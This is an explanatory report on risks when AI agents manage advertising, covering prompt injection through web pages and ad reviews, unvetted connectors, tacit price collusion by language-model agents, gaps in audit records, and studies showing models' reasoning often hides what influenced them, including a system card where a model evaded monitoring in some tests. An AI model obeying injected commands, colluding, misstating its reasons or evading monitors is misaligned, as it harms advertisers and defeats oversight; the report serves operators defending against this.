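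This finding needs some caution. The published rates for individual models, such as 93.3%, 86.7% and 80%, are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model in each setting. Taking the first offer also does no harm if the others are no better, and the researchers may have used identical businesses here, as they did to test whether the order of search results mattered. But an agent that pays before the other offers arrive can't know whether they are better. AdCP allows for slow replies, so an operator could reduce the problem by making the agent wait until a deadline before comparing offers.

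### What a sales claim is worth

Every model in the Microsoft test is now more than a year old. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, published a more precise test in October 2026, though their main model was again GPT-4o. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one of them, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen it. Then they raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. In symbols, the sentence is worth

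PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½,

where g is the extra price as a percentage and S(g) is the share of trials in which the model still picks the product with the sentence. The researchers varied which product had the sentence and which came first, because models also tend to pick the first option.

In 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, six of the additions won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, so they looked equally powerful. But their price equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If ad space worked the same way, which nobody has shown, a publisher using the strongest sentence could charge about $12.14 per thousand views against an identical rival's $10 and still win half the time. The lamp shop's $1,000 would then buy about 82,000 views instead of 100,000.

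Popularity can be a sign of quality, so paying more for a popular product isn't necessarily a mistake, and Buecheler and colleagues don't claim that it is. But a seller can tell a buying agent that a product is popular whether or not it's true.

Simulations with a newer model suggest that buyers don't necessarily learn from bad purchases. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on goods whose quality the buyer can't easily judge even after paying, such as a possibly unnecessary car repair. Over several rounds, sellers lowered their prices, buyers entered the market once prices were low enough, and sellers got away with widespread fraud because buyers seemed to judge them mostly by price. In one-off dealings, the agents were generally much worse than people at cooperating.

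Ad space resembles these goods. The lamp shop can count views and sales, but it can't easily check how many of A's readers were furnishing a home. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) models an easier case, in which buyers learn the true quality after each purchase and remember it. An advertiser would need independent measurement to learn that.

### Instructions hidden in content

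A false claim misleads an agent about the facts, whereas in prompt injection an attacker tries to take over the agent's instructions by placing commands in content it is likely to read. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations* warns that a model that obeys such commands may do things its user never intended, including sending private data to an outsider.

The damage depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only read an ad account might produce a misleading report, while one with write access might change a budget. The attack can also enter through one connector and act through another, for example when an email contains instructions that affect an ad account. A trustworthy connector doesn't prevent this because, as OpenAI points out, all the content it can reach would have to be trustworthy too. A marketing team's tools are full of text from strangers, such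 as sign-up forms, product reviews and customer emails.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes separate reports by Google and the security firm Forcepoint, which both found these attacks on live web pages. Google searched a collection of two to three billion pages a month, focusing on static sites such as blogs and forums. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* notes that reviews and data feeds can also carry injected instructions.

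The case closest to advertising comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In March 2026, it reported its first observed case of hidden web content intended to get an ad past an AI reviewer. Finding the content establishes that somebody tried this, but not that a reviewer approved the ad. The target was a system that checks ads rather than one that buys them, but a buying agent does a similar job when it reads a publisher's pages to decide whether they suit a brand, and the publisher has a financial reason to influence that decision.

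Sellers have an incentive to mislead buying agents. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier research in which specially written pages made commercial AI search assistants promote one seller's products and disparage those of its competitors. Each seller gained by using such pages, but as more sellers used them, the assistants recommended everyone's products less often.

### Connectors that nobody has checked

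A connector can mislead an agent even if all the content it carries is honest, because the model learns what each tool does from descriptions that the connector's developer writes. The developer also controls what happens when the agent calls a tool, so a tool described as "get campaign report" could do something else as well.

AI providers are fairly open about how little of this they check. Anthropic's *Connector verification* sets out three labels:

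| Label in Claude | What Anthropic has checked |
|---|---|
| Verified | Quality and security |
| Community | Automated checks only, with no in-depth review |
| Custom | Nothing |

Verified connectors get some vetting, although a Search Engine Journal columnist says that nobody vets these connectors for users. He quotes a warning from the screen where users add a connector, that Anthropic "cannot verify that they will work as intended or that they won't change". Even a verified connector's developer can change its tools at any time. A change could cause trouble without being malicious, for example if a budget tool switched from cents to whole currency units.

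According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, a custom connector whose address matches a service in Anthropic's directory appears under that service's name and branding, without the "Custom" label. An employee who sees a familiar name may assume that Anthropic has reviewed the connector.

OpenAI likewise says that it does not develop or verify custom connectors. It recommends servers that the service provider hosts, but this advice is hard to follow for Google Ads because an agent that changes budgets or bids needs a custom connector or one from another company.

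Confirmation prompts offer only partial protection. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls full read and write access "powerful but dangerous" and explains that ChatGPT asks for confirmation before write actions by default. ChatGPT recognises read-only tools by a label that the connector supplies, and OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere that a tool labelled read-only can still make changes. If a connector mislabels a tool, whether by mistake or by design, the tool can therefore make changes without a prompt.

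A connector can also collect more data than it needs. OpenAI's example is a flight-booking tool that requests the user's income and a summary of the conversation. A marketing agent with profit margins and client emails in its context could pass them to a budget tool that requests "background".

Claude's Research feature combines several of these risks because it can call connector tools without further approval while it works through hundreds of outside sources. Anthropic advises users to turn off tools that can make changes before using Research with a custom connector.

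### Agents that bid or price against each other

Agents can also affect each other by competing. Competitors collude when they keep prices away from the level that competition would produce. The collusion is tacit if they do this without any agreement, because each learns that aggressive moves provoke retaliation.

Suppose two lamp shops compete for 100 clicks a day, each worth $3 to either shop, in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. If they compete hard, bids approach $3 and neither earns much. If both bid 50 cents and split the clicks, each earns $125 a day (50 × $2.50). A shop that secretly bids 51 cents gets all 100 clicks and earns $249, which is $124 more. If the rival notices the next day and returns to bidding $3, the cheater has gained $124 once but loses the $125 a day it was earning before. If the rival takes 30 days to notice, the cheater gains $3,720 first. Low bids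 therefore last only where competitors can see each other's bids and respond quickly.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Their prices rose above the competitive level without instructions to collude, and innocent-looking differences in the wording of their prompts affected how high prices went. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a simulation in which firms run by language models with a memory of past rounds divided up a market without communicating directly. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) cites another in which agents tacitly colluded when they met repeatedly in an auction.

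None of these results comes from a live ad auction. *Institutional AI* cites a 2016 study of a live market, which found that automated pricing software was widespread on Amazon Marketplace. The study shows that programs often compete with each other, but it doesn't show that they collude, and it didn't cover language models or ads.

There are good reasons to doubt that the simulated results would carry over to real ad platforms. Advertisers on Google or Meta don't see each other's individual bids, and the set of competitors changes from one auction to the next. When the platform's automated bidder chooses the individual bids, an agent would find it hard to tell that a rival is keeping its bids low, or to punish a rival that secretly raises them. The platform also loses money when bids are low, and it can raise its minimum price.

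These obstacles are weaker in some cases. A specialised search term may have only two or three regular bidders. The Search Engine Journal columnist's company sells a connector that gives agents data on how much an account overlaps with its competitors. An agency could also run one agent for two competing lamp shops. That agent would have both shops' targets, so it could hold bids down without inferring anything from the auction.

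Who loses depends on which side colludes. If bidders hold down their bids, the platform loses money and the advertisers gain, at least until a regulator intervenes. Advertisers pay more when sellers' agents keep prices up. Direct deals between agents resemble the simulations more than auctions do, because a buyer may deal with only a few sellers, whose agents quote prices and can adjust them from one deal to the next.

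A platform and its sellers could also exploit a buying agent together without agreeing to. *Institutional AI* cites research by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the same biases in shopping agents. For example, a platform might learn which offer to list first while a seller learns which sentence to add, and both would harm the buyer.

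## Which decisions leave no record, and why operators want one

An operator usually discovers that an agent has made a bad decision, or that a seller has misled the agent, because sales are weak or the bill is high. To find out what happened, the operator can start with the ad platform's change history, a list of edits to the account that Google and Meta both keep in detail. But an agent does much of its work before the edit, in a chat, a spreadsheet or another program, where the platform can't record it.

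### What the platforms' histories contain

Google's change history goes back two years. Google's *About change history* describes a timeline that shows each edit alongside the account's clicks, conversions and costs, so an operator can see which edits came just before a drop in sales. According to Google's *Review your account history*, the history includes edits to budgets, bids, keywords, ads, audiences and the actions that count as conversions. A program that reads the history through the API gets more detail about each edit, including the old and new values, the user's email address and the type of software that made the edit, but only for the past 30 days. An agent investigating a decline that began in the spring may see only the past month's edits, unless somebody saved the earlier ones.

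Meta's *Ad Account, Activities* describes a similarly structured log, which lists each event's time and type (such as "Campaign budget updated"), the item that changed, and the actor and application involved. A program that requests the log gets one week of events by default. In Ads Manager, the record went back to January 2014 for most accounts, according to an old Meta help page copied in Brandee's *View Facebook ad account history* (2019), though Meta may have changed this since. By contrast, B2Linked, an agency that specialises in LinkedIn ads, says LinkedIn has no built-in change history and suggests asking LinkedIn's support team what changed.

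Google's change history is detailed, but the company acknowledges that it may omit some changes to account-level settings and some that Google representatives make during consultations. Google also limits the detail shown for each entry and recommends edits that affect fewer than 2,000 items. An agent could change 2,000 keywords before anyone noticed, though few people would change that many by hand.

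The API may also omit edits that appear in the interface. Google's change history is supposed to include edits made in Google Ads Editor, its program for bulk edits. But Rabaute (2025), a developer, wrote on Google's API forum that his query returned every change except those. If an employee made a damaging edit in that program, an agent investigating through the API could miss it and attribute the damage to something else.

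### Person, application or agent

The change history in Google Ads can often show that an edit came from outside the interface, but not that an AI agent made it. The user column shows a person's email address for an edit made in the interface, and may show "Google Ads API" or the name of a tool for one made through the API. CData's *ADO.NET Provider for Google Ads*, a manual for a data connector, lists 14 possible values for the software behind a change, including scripts, automated rules and the mobile app. None of them stands for an AI agent, so an agent's edit could look the same as one from an ordinary reporting tool with write access. An agent operating the website through a browser would presumably appear as the person whose login it used.

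On Meta, the actor recorded for a change may be a user or an application, according to the data company Adverity. The separate application field is useful because developers can connect agents through their own Meta apps, as Levitan and Patel explain. An unfamiliar app name beside a budget change would narrow the search for what made it. But if an agency runs five agents through one app, the name won't distinguish between them. Meta's *Activity logs* describes a tool that lets a connected agent filter the history by item, time, type of event or user, but lists no filter for agents.

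The user's name in the log can be misleading too, because an agent on Meta works through a person's own login. The marketing agency Elevarus gives the example of an administrator with access to eight ad accounts in insurance, home heating and mortgages, all of which the agent could change. If that administrator's name appears, they may have made the edit themselves, approved the agent's proposal, or known nothing about it.

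Meta may have better information than it shows the operator. In *llms.txt for developers.facebook.com*, a file of guidance for AI tools, Meta asks agents to include their name and version in every request, and recommends adding the name of the language model. The activity log's documented fields include none of these, except perhaps the agent's name, if the application shares it. The agent's own software supplies the model's name, and developers can leave it out.

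### Decisions that never reach the history

Even a history that correctly identified the agent would omit the figures it read. Suppose the lamp shop's agent cuts a campaign that shows a CPA of $33, and late conversions then bring the figure down to $20. Someone who checks the updated report will see no reason for the cut, because the campaign appears to have been on target. They might suspect that the agent misread the report, when it actually read the report correctly but didn't allow for conversion delay. The two problems need different fixes, and they could tell which one occurred only if they had a copy of the figures from the time of the decision.

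The history leaves out the operator's instructions too, so a budget cut looks the same whether the agent followed this morning's request, an old rule in a client brief or a command hidden on a web page. It also omits the options the agent rejected, which might have included waiting another day or cutting the budget by $5 instead of $40. An operator who knew those options could judge whether the agent had understood the situation.

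An agent that decides to do nothing leaves no entry, although the decision can be expensive. If the lamp shop's agent waits 30 days while a doubled CPA costs the shop $750, the change history for those days is blank, just as it would be if the agent had never run. Liapakis, who let an agent manage his Meta ads for a month, had it write a log every day, including days when it deliberately left the account alone.

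Checks that an agent never makes are even harder to record. Until day 16, Liapakis's agent didn't look at who was signing up, and a log of its earlier actions would contain no entry for the missing check. Someone would have to think of the check themselves to notice that it wasn't in the log.

Some of the work may also happen in a second agent. Each morning, Liapakis's agent started a separate process that read and summarised all the previous logs. The main agent then used that summary to make decisions. If a summary left out a warning from day 5 about a mistake, the main agent could repeat it, and an operator who kept only the main agent's final decision could not find out why.

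The platform bidder makes the most unrecorded choices, because the history shows a new target but not the individual bids that follow from it. Platforms also run experiments, and the November 2021 version of Google's US advertising terms allowed it to run tests that affected ad quality, prices and bid adjustments during auctions without notifying the customer. So a drop in results the day after an agent's edit could come from the edit, the bidder's response or a test the operator never knew about.

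### One budget increase, recorded in two ways

On day 12, Liapakis's agent raised his daily budget from $50 to $60. A basic change-history entry would contain only the two amounts, the time, and the user or application that made the change. In its own log, the agent also recorded its hypothesis that one whiteboard-style ad had kept its cost per lead below $2 "with sufficient spend". It rated its confidence as medium to high, because the cost had been below target for three days in a row but the sample was still small. It also recorded that the budget should go back to $50 if the seven-day cost per lead rose above $3.

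| What the operator wants to know | Bare history entry | Liapakis's log entry |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the budget change? | From $50 to $60 | From $50 to $60 |
| Whose access did the agent use? | The user or application | Not recorded |
| Why did it raise the budget? | Not recorded | One ad's low cost per lead |
| How strong was the evidence? | Not recorded | Three good days, small sample |
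| When should it reverse the change? | Not recorded | Seven-day cost above $3 |
| What else did it consider? | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Were the leads suitable customers? | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The fuller entry is much more useful, and it also lets a reader find weaknesses in the decision. "Sufficient spend" is hard to reconcile with a sample that was "still small". The hypothesis describes what the ad had already achieved, not what the extra $10 a day would achieve. Suppose $50 had been buying 25 leads and $60 bought 28. The three extra leads would cost $3.33 each, but the agent's condition for reversal wouldn't be met, because the average cost would rise only from $2.00 to $2.14, well below the $3 limit.

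The entry also leaves out the $1,500 total for the month. If the campaign had spent its full $50 a day through day 12, the remaining $900 would have lasted only 15 days at $60 a day and run out on day 27. The account spent $1,493 over 31 days, so either it spent less than its daily budget on some days or the agent later lowered the budget. Liapakis doesn't say which.

A condition for reversal can direct attention to the wrong change. After Liapakis restricted his sign-up form to work email addresses, the cost per lead rose above $50. That would have pushed the seven-day figure past $3 within a few days, if it wasn't already, and the agent's rule would then have called for a $50 budget. But the form change was probably the cause, and Meta's history did not include it because the form was on his website. Liapakis knew about the change because he had made it, but in a larger company, the person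 investigating the ads might not know.

Over the month, the agent wrote more than 5,500 lines of this kind and saved them in Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of files. Liapakis says no human marketer would write so much, and that few record why they paused an ad on a particular Tuesday. A person's undocumented decision can be just as hard to reconstruct, but employees can usually remember something about their decisions, whereas Liapakis's agent started each day with no memory beyond its notes.

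### Scattered chats and silent failures

Most agents don't keep a log like this unless someone sets one up. When a person manages ads through a chat assistant, the instructions and stated reasons remain in the conversation. The Search Engine Journal columnist notes that to find out which keyword you added, you have to find the right chat and then the right place in it.

One person with one account can manage this, but at an agency, three employees might work on the lamp shop's campaigns with two different assistants. The change history lists all their edits together, but the reasons are in separate conversations, possibly under personal logins. If an employee leaves and the agency closes their login, it may lose the only explanation of a bid strategy that is still running.

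Scheduled tasks create a different problem, because nobody is watching when they run. The columnist's task that looks for wasteful search terms, for example, fails silently if the connector that sends its follow-up email breaks. He considers partial failures like this harder to detect than a complete crash. If the task could also pause search terms, it might keep changing the account every week while the owner, who had received no email, assumed nothing needed changing.

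He learned this from a much simpler program, a script he wrote years ago to record an account's Quality Score (Google's rating of ads and keywords) and email a weekly report. On a large account, the script reached its 30-minute limit and stopped without an error message. Nobody noticed the missing emails until the client asked for the report. By then the data could not be recovered, because Google didn't offer past Quality Scores until 2017.

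### The precedent of Google Ads scripts

Scripts are short programs that advertisers run inside Google Ads to automate changes. By the columnist's account, Google released them to a limited group in June 2012 and to all advertisers that September. People copied scripts from blog posts without fully understanding them, and nobody wrote down what each one did. After the people who installed them left the company, some scripts ran unsupervised for two years, others stopped without anyone noticing for six months, and eventually somebody had to ask what was changing the bids.

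Agencies did eventually adopt shared script libraries, version control, alerts for failures and lists of what was running where. The columnist says these came years after scripts did, and that all the damage happened in between. His evidence is his own experience and conversations with agencies, and he gives no figures for how common the problem was or what it cost. He also runs a company that sells ad management software, including a connector for agents. Still, his account is plausible, and the problem didn't require advanced AI, only programs that were easy to install and kept running after everyone had forgotten them.

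Agents are likely to be harder to trace than scripts were. An investigator can read an old script's code and work out what it will do with a given set of figures. With an agent, the investigator might find the instruction "keep the CPA near $20", which doesn't show how the model interpreted it on a particular day. The columnist writes that a broken script does the wrong thing consistently, while a hallucinating agent "does the wrong thing creatively". Google's change records also have a separate label for scripts but none for agents.

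### What operators need records for

Agencies have begun looking for better records. In Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging*, a director at the agency Rise says she wants to be able to "reconstruct what happened and why". Her agency has been testing media-buying agents with a supermarket client since June, using an audit log from the ad technology company PubMatic.

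Operators can use such records to undo a mistake without also undoing good changes. Google lets operators reverse most edits from the past 30 days, but if several appear in the same row, its undo button reverses all of them. If an agent raises a budget and fixes a faulty location setting, and both edits appear in one row, undoing the budget increase would bring back the faulty setting. Some conversions take up to 90 days to appear, so the 30-day limit may pass before the results are complete. To reverse an edit after that, the operator has to restore the old values by hand.

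Agencies also need records to explain their bills. Say the lamp shop agrees to spend $50 a day, and after day 12 of a 30-day month the agency's agent raises the budget to $60. If the campaign spends its full budget, the shop pays $1,680 instead of $1,500. The change history accounts for the extra $180, but it can't show that the shop agreed to the increase.

Platform rules require some disclosure to clients. Google's 2021 terms required agencies to report spending, clicks and ad views to each client at least monthly. Swipe Insight's *Facebook Updates Transparency Rules for Ad-Buying Solutions* describes a Meta rule that, from 3 February 2027, requires companies that buy ads for others to disclose spending, fees and campaign settings on request. A client could get all of this information and still not know why an agent chose those settings.

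The agent's running costs also complicate billing. Digiday reports that PubMatic's audit log didn't show what an agent's work cost in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. The agency Rise estimated the cost from its licence and token spending, staff time and the share of the budget that reached actual advertising. One of its executives called this "a very rough math equation". At another agency, Dept, some employees had used 1.5 million tokens in a day. To charge each client for its share, an agency has to record token usage by client.

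Google's 2021 terms required customers to contest a charge within 60 days of the invoice date or lose the right to do so. Google revised the terms in July 2026, so operators should check the current deadline. Suppose the lamp shop suspects that fake clicks doubled its bill, but its agent also doubled its bids that week. Without a record of when the bids changed, the shop would struggle to work out how much of the increase came from fake clicks and how much from the higher bids.

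Records also show who authorised a change. Dept's technology chief told Digiday that "every deliverable has an accountable human", whether an AI or a junior employee did the work. To apply that principle, an agency must know who gave the agent its permissions, who set the task and who approved the change, if anyone did. These may be three different people, and the change history may list the login of a fourth.

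### Who pays under the contracts

The platforms' terms leave little doubt that the advertiser pays for ads an agent buys. Google's 2021 terms made customers solely responsible for their ads, their targeting decisions and the use of their accounts. Those terms didn't mention AI agents, but Google's agreement for API users applies the ordinary advertising terms to any account managed through the API, which is how most outside agents make changes. Changes an agent makes with valid credentials would therefore almost certainly count as the customer's own use of the account.

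The 2021 terms also limited what a customer could recover. A cancelled ad would generally stop running within eight business hours, and the customer still had to pay for everything shown before then. For most claims, damages couldn't exceed what the customer owed Google for the 30 days before the problem began, though this limit didn't apply to the customer's duty to pay for ads.

The July 2026 revision of the Google Ads terms covers Google's own automation, not outside agents. The agency Common Thread Collective quotes a new clause that lets Google use automated features to "format, select, or generate targets, ads, or destinations" for the customer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Terms of Service Updated For AI Changes After 8 Years* notes that the advertiser is responsible for the results and that Google removed wording that described such features as optional. Anthony Higman,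 the founder of the ad agency AdSQUIRE, objects in SEO Day's *Google Ads* that advertisers answer for choices Google can make without them. His objection is stronger for these features than for an outside agent, because the operator has chosen to connect the agent.

Meta puts responsibility on both the operator and the developer. Its guidance on MCP servers binds users and the agents acting for them to its Platform Terms. Meta also warns that an agent can use any permission the user has granted, even when it is following malicious instructions hidden in something it read. Meta's *Best Practices* holds a developer "financially and operationally responsible" for its app and its use of the Ads API. If a software company's agent overspends a shop's budget, these rules protect Meta, but how the shop and the software company divide the loss depends on their contract.

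Google's 2021 terms required an agency to bind its clients to them, and made the agency liable for a client's obligations if it didn't. The terms didn't specify whether an agency must refund a client whose budget its agent wasted. Agency contracts are usually private, and no published one appears to address this directly. Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying* describes a wrong price per thousand views as a mistake for which the agency could be held responsible. One agency executive quoted there thought it reasonable to worry that an agent could spend a quarter's budget in a weekend. If that happened, the agency and the client would probably argue about what the client had authorised, and a change history that showed only an employee's name beside each edit wouldn't settle the dispute.

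## Whether an agent's stated reasons explain what it did

When the records don't show why an agent changed a bid, the operator can ask it. The director at the agency Rise told Digiday that with her audit log she can ask "why did you make that change?" An agent will nearly always answer, but how well the answer explains the change depends partly on when the model wrote it and whether another model rewrote it before the operator read it.

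### Before the action, in summary, or afterwards

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Suppose the lamp shop's agent cuts a bid from $1 to 75 cents. In its chain of thought, it might compare the campaign's CPA with last week's, consider waiting a day and then settle on a cut. Because the model could draw on this text when choosing the bid, the text may have shaped the decision.

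Operators rarely get to read a model's raw reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, explains that no setting returns it. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but for the newest Claude models they have to request it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, and Google offers summaries of Gemini's reasoning if the developer turns them on. An operator who wants the original text can use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run.

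Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary of an agent's reasoning may drop hedging and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. For example, if the original reads "CPA is up, but on five sales this could be chance", a summary that keeps only "CPA is up" makes a doubtful decision look confident. They didn't measure how often this happens.

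An explanation that the operator requests after the action is weaker evidence, because the model composes it from whatever text it has at that point, such as the instructions, the report and the record of the cut. That text may not include the reasoning the model wrote before acting. OpenAI's guide describes a conversation in which the system carries inputs and outputs forward but discards the reasoning. Newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning if the developer's software sends it back. In a new chat, the agent has only the records that somebody gives it.

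Without its earlier reasoning, the agent has to infer from the file why it cut a bid, much as a colleague would. If the report shows that CPA rose from $20 to $40, the agent can write that it cut the bid because CPA rose. The figure is accurate, but the same file might also show low stock or a falling click rate, and either would be an equally convincing explanation.

### Tests with planted hints

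Researchers can't read a model's actual reasons off its inner workings, so they often plant a possible cause and check whether the model mentions it. The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. They then calculated

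faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when models used a hint in the prompt to reach an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detail wasn't a sign of honesty. When further training led models to exploit the hints for reward, they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

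Those models are now old. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and models switched to it in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't consistently more faithful.

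The results also depended on the kind of hint and the scoring method. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other accepted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", as sufficient evidence and used three other models to judge the remaining cases.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrases plus three models |
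|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The 43-point gap for expert opinions probably arises because a model can mention the professor without giving the professor's view as its reason. An agent might likewise write "the client dislikes this campaign" and then justify a cut entirely by CPA. The low rate for previous answers also matters because many marketing agents read their own earlier notes. An agent might repeat a decision because it made the same one yesterday, but cite today's figures as its reason.

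These results do not show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Young ran each question only once with each hint. The settings kept randomness low, but some answers may have changed by chance, and in those cases the reasoning could not be expected to acknowledge a hint that had no effect.

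Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained them, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress mention of the hint in their answers, but that may be too strong, because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer and gave them little reason to discuss the hint. Still, someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the mentions of the hint.

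*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions that contained no planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently each time. An operator could test for this by asking, in separate chats, whether campaign A deserves more money than campaign B and whether B deserves more than A. If the agent answers yes to both and cites real figures each time, the figures didn't determine its answer.

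None of these experiments involved advertising. A question with one planted hint is much simpler than an ad account with dozens of figures and several old instructions, so operators can't use the percentages to estimate how often an agent misstates its reasons for a bid.

### Why imperfect reasoning can still be useful

An agent's reasoning text can reveal a problem even when it is incomplete. Suppose an agent keeps reading one-day sales figures instead of seven-day figures, and mentions this in only a quarter of its decisions. If each mention is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of ten decisions reveals the mistake is 94% (1 − 0.75¹⁰). However, somebody has to read the reasoning for all ten, and the calculation fails if the agent consistently leaves out this detail. The absence of any mention therefore doesn't show that nothing is wrong.

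Researchers use the term monitorability for how well a human or automated reader can detect a particular behaviour from what a model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which one model answers questions about what another did, such as whether a planted change in the task affected its answer. The monitoring model performed substantially better when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI has also said that such monitoring helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

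Reading the reasoning isn't always enough to catch errors in it, though. Li, Ma and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to assess other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one model, the jury's verdicts matched human labels 42% of the time; labelling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. Across three models, the jury rejected only 4 of the 34 analyses that people had judged incorrect. It unanimously accepted one that used technical language to describe an impossible error.

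If an agency uses a second model to approve its agent's explanations, that model could also pass a confident paragraph about auction pressure and ad fatigue that the account data don't support. Two human experts who assessed the analyses agreed moderately, so the task was difficult but feasible.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The case for relying on written reasoning weakened in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When instructed to evade monitoring in tests, it sometimes succeeded.

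OpenAI cautions that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that asked for it, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. It also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. But the system card reports that Astra was less monitorable than Sol under normal conditions too, mostly because it writes shorter reasoning and more often writes almost none. The gap mostly narrowed when Astra wrote more.

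Two of the normal tests are more worrying for anyone who wants to know why an agent cut a bid. In these, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". The difference between Astra and Sol remained even with longer reasoning. In the test involving patients' opinions, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did. The reasoning therefore isn't always more revealing than the final answer, and an operator who has both should read both.

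Another test measured how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. With medium-length reasoning, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. When OpenAI told Astra not to think about a trivia question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, so it evidently didn't work out the answer in the written text.

Small marketing decisions may need no written reasoning either. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) estimate that, without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.5 can complete half of the tasks that take a person about three minutes. They found that this task length has doubled roughly every year, and they forecast, with uncertainty, that it could pass seven minutes by 2028. Comparing a CPA with a target and lowering a bid could easily take a person less than three minutes. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude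 may also skip its reasoning step for a simple request, leaving nothing to summarise.

Observers disagree about how long models' reasoning will remain useful. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* says that within a year, reasoning very likely won't be able to do what people now expect of it. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts who worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting and extending its design until models' reasoning became unreadable. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard.

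OpenAI can monitor Astra's full reasoning, but its customers, including marketing operators, get summaries at most. The tests in the system card don't show that monitoring summaries works as well as monitoring the full reasoning, and Li, Ma and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Rerunning a bid cut

An operator can test a stated reason directly by rerunning the decision with one thing changed. Suppose the agent says it cut the bid because CPA rose from $20 to $40. The operator saves everything the model received and replaces the real connector with a stand-in that returns the saved data and records bid changes without sending them to the platform. The operator then runs the agent many times on the original report and many times on a version in which CPA stayed at $20.

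The operator can't change CPA without also changing spending or sales. If the report still lists $200 in spending and five sales, an agent may notice that the CPA should be $40, not $20. One solution is to prepare two altered versions. The last two columns give invented results that would support different conclusions.

| Saved report | Spending | Sales | CPA | Cuts in 20 runs, example 1 | Cuts in 20 runs, example 2 |
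|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $200 | 5 | $40 | 16 | 16 |
| More sales | $200 | 10 | $20 | 4 | 4 |
| Less spending | $100 | 5 | $20 | 5 | 15 |

In the first example, the agent usually leaves the bid alone when CPA is $20, however the operator lowered the CPA. This supports the agent's stated reason. In the second, the agent still cuts the bid when CPA is $20 but sales are low, so it was probably reacting to the number of sales and not to the CPA it cited, although the figure it gave was real.

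The size of the effect is

D = share of runs with a cut at $40 − share of runs with a cut at $20.

For the first two rows, D is 80% − 20%, or 60 percentage points. A model can make different choices from identical data, so a single pair of runs can't measure D. If an agent cut the bid in a random half of its runs, regardless of CPA, a quarter of pairs (0.5 × 0.5) would still show a cut at $40 and no cut at $20, and would appear to confirm the explanation. With 20 runs of each version, chance could plausibly move the 60-point difference by about 25 points either way, so the effect would still be clear. A 15-point difference would be too small to trust with so few runs, and detecting it reliably would take a few hundred runs of each version.

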